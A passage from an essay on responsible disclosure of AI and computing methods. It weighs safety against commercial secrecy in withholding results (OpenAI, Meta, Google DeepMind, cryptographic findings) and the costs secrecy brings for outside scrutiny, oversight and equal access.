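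Careful websites store passwords in a form that takes a deliberately slow computation to check, which limits how many guesses a thief who steals the database can try. A method that made this computation 1,000 times faster would let the thief try 1,000 times as many guesses in the same time. Its author could identify this specific hazard before publishing, and a few months' notice would be useful because websites could respond by making the computation longer.

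Some regulation also depends on methods being slow. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. If a new method cut training computation tenfold, a developer could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold in response, so the author might reasonably tell them before publishing. If the method saved only 20%, telling them on the day of publication would be enough.

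The case for holding back most general-purpose methods is weak because no safeguard relies on the computation being slow or difficult. But this test can miss some harms. Nobody had set up a safeguard that relied on image generators being hard to adapt, yet people in photographs were safer from deepfakes before LoRA reduced the computing power needed to adapt them. In such cases the author has nobody in charge of a safeguard to warn, and may do better to talk to the websites that could refuse to host abusive tools than to delay release for a fixed number of days.

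### Safety or commercial secrecy?

Companies also withhold methods to keep them from competitors, and can sincerely have this motive and a concern for safety at once. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of its 2023 technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, which had released many of its models, would need to be careful about what it made open, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Releasing less would also have given Meta's rivals less help.

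The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that staff found it harder to publish results that competitors could use or that made Google's Gemini model look bad. A person close to the company said it still published security flaws after giving the affected firms time to fix them. Of the two delays, only the one for security flaws gives someone outside the company time to repair a problem before the public learns of it.

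Outsiders can look for signs that a company is withholding a method for safety. The company should be able to name the hazard, at least in general terms, should have told someone who can reduce it, and should withhold only what would help an attacker. If it calls an optimiser too dangerous to publish but uses it in every product, competition is probably part of the reason for withholding it, although the company might believe that it can use the optimiser safely and others can't.

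By these signs, the restrictions on the cryptographic findings seem to be mainly for safety. The companies informed the government, supported a public warning and paid to move their own systems early. Their decision not to publish "exact discovery timelines" is harder to classify, because the timelines might reveal how hard the weaknesses are to find but would also let the public judge how promptly the companies reported them.

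OpenAI published its algorithms but not the model that found them, which Harvey calls only "the unnamed Model". That model is far more useful as a general-purpose tool than a galactic algorithm is. OpenAI may have good safety reasons for keeping it private, but it would have commercial reasons to do so even if the model were harmless.

A restriction can be justified even when the company imposing it profits from it, but that company is badly placed to judge how much secrecy the public needs. A reviewer with no stake in the company can see the evidence and publish a conclusion without the details, as the cryptographers did for Anthropic.

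### What restraint costs

Secrecy reduces scrutiny. Maier reports that an outsider was able to rebuild and recheck OpenAI's proof about the Fourier transform because OpenAI published it in a form that a computer can check. Only people whom the companies or governments have briefed can check the cryptographic weaknesses in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness also lets outsiders monitor the laboratories, so an exception to openness for dangerous results can weaken supervision where the public needs it most.

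The reviewers may also need oversight. VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models without saying so publicly. The conflict of interest that troubled academics around 1980 also remains. Wheatley quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian, who complains that with the NSA nobody knows whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge.

Access also becomes unequal. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the firm had been briefed, that the matter was a big deal and that the details had to wait. Cloudflare can use what it learned to plan, while a small hospital has to act on the public warning alone. Wheatley adds that if the NSA does require clearances, foreign employees may have to stop work on research they wrote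 themselves.

Repairs can also take longer when fewer people know what is wrong. The NSA urged immediate action while officials saw no immediate threat. These positions are compatible because replacing encryption takes years, but without the details, an administrator with a limited budget can't tell which system to replace first.

Holding back an ordinary statistical method may do the most harm by delaying the correction of its errors. If a company keeps a fast approximation private but uses it to price insurance or screen patients, the errors affect its customers and no outside statistician can find them. Rubinstein and Hopkins could work out how to correct the standard influence estimate for high-leverage points because the formula had been public for decades.
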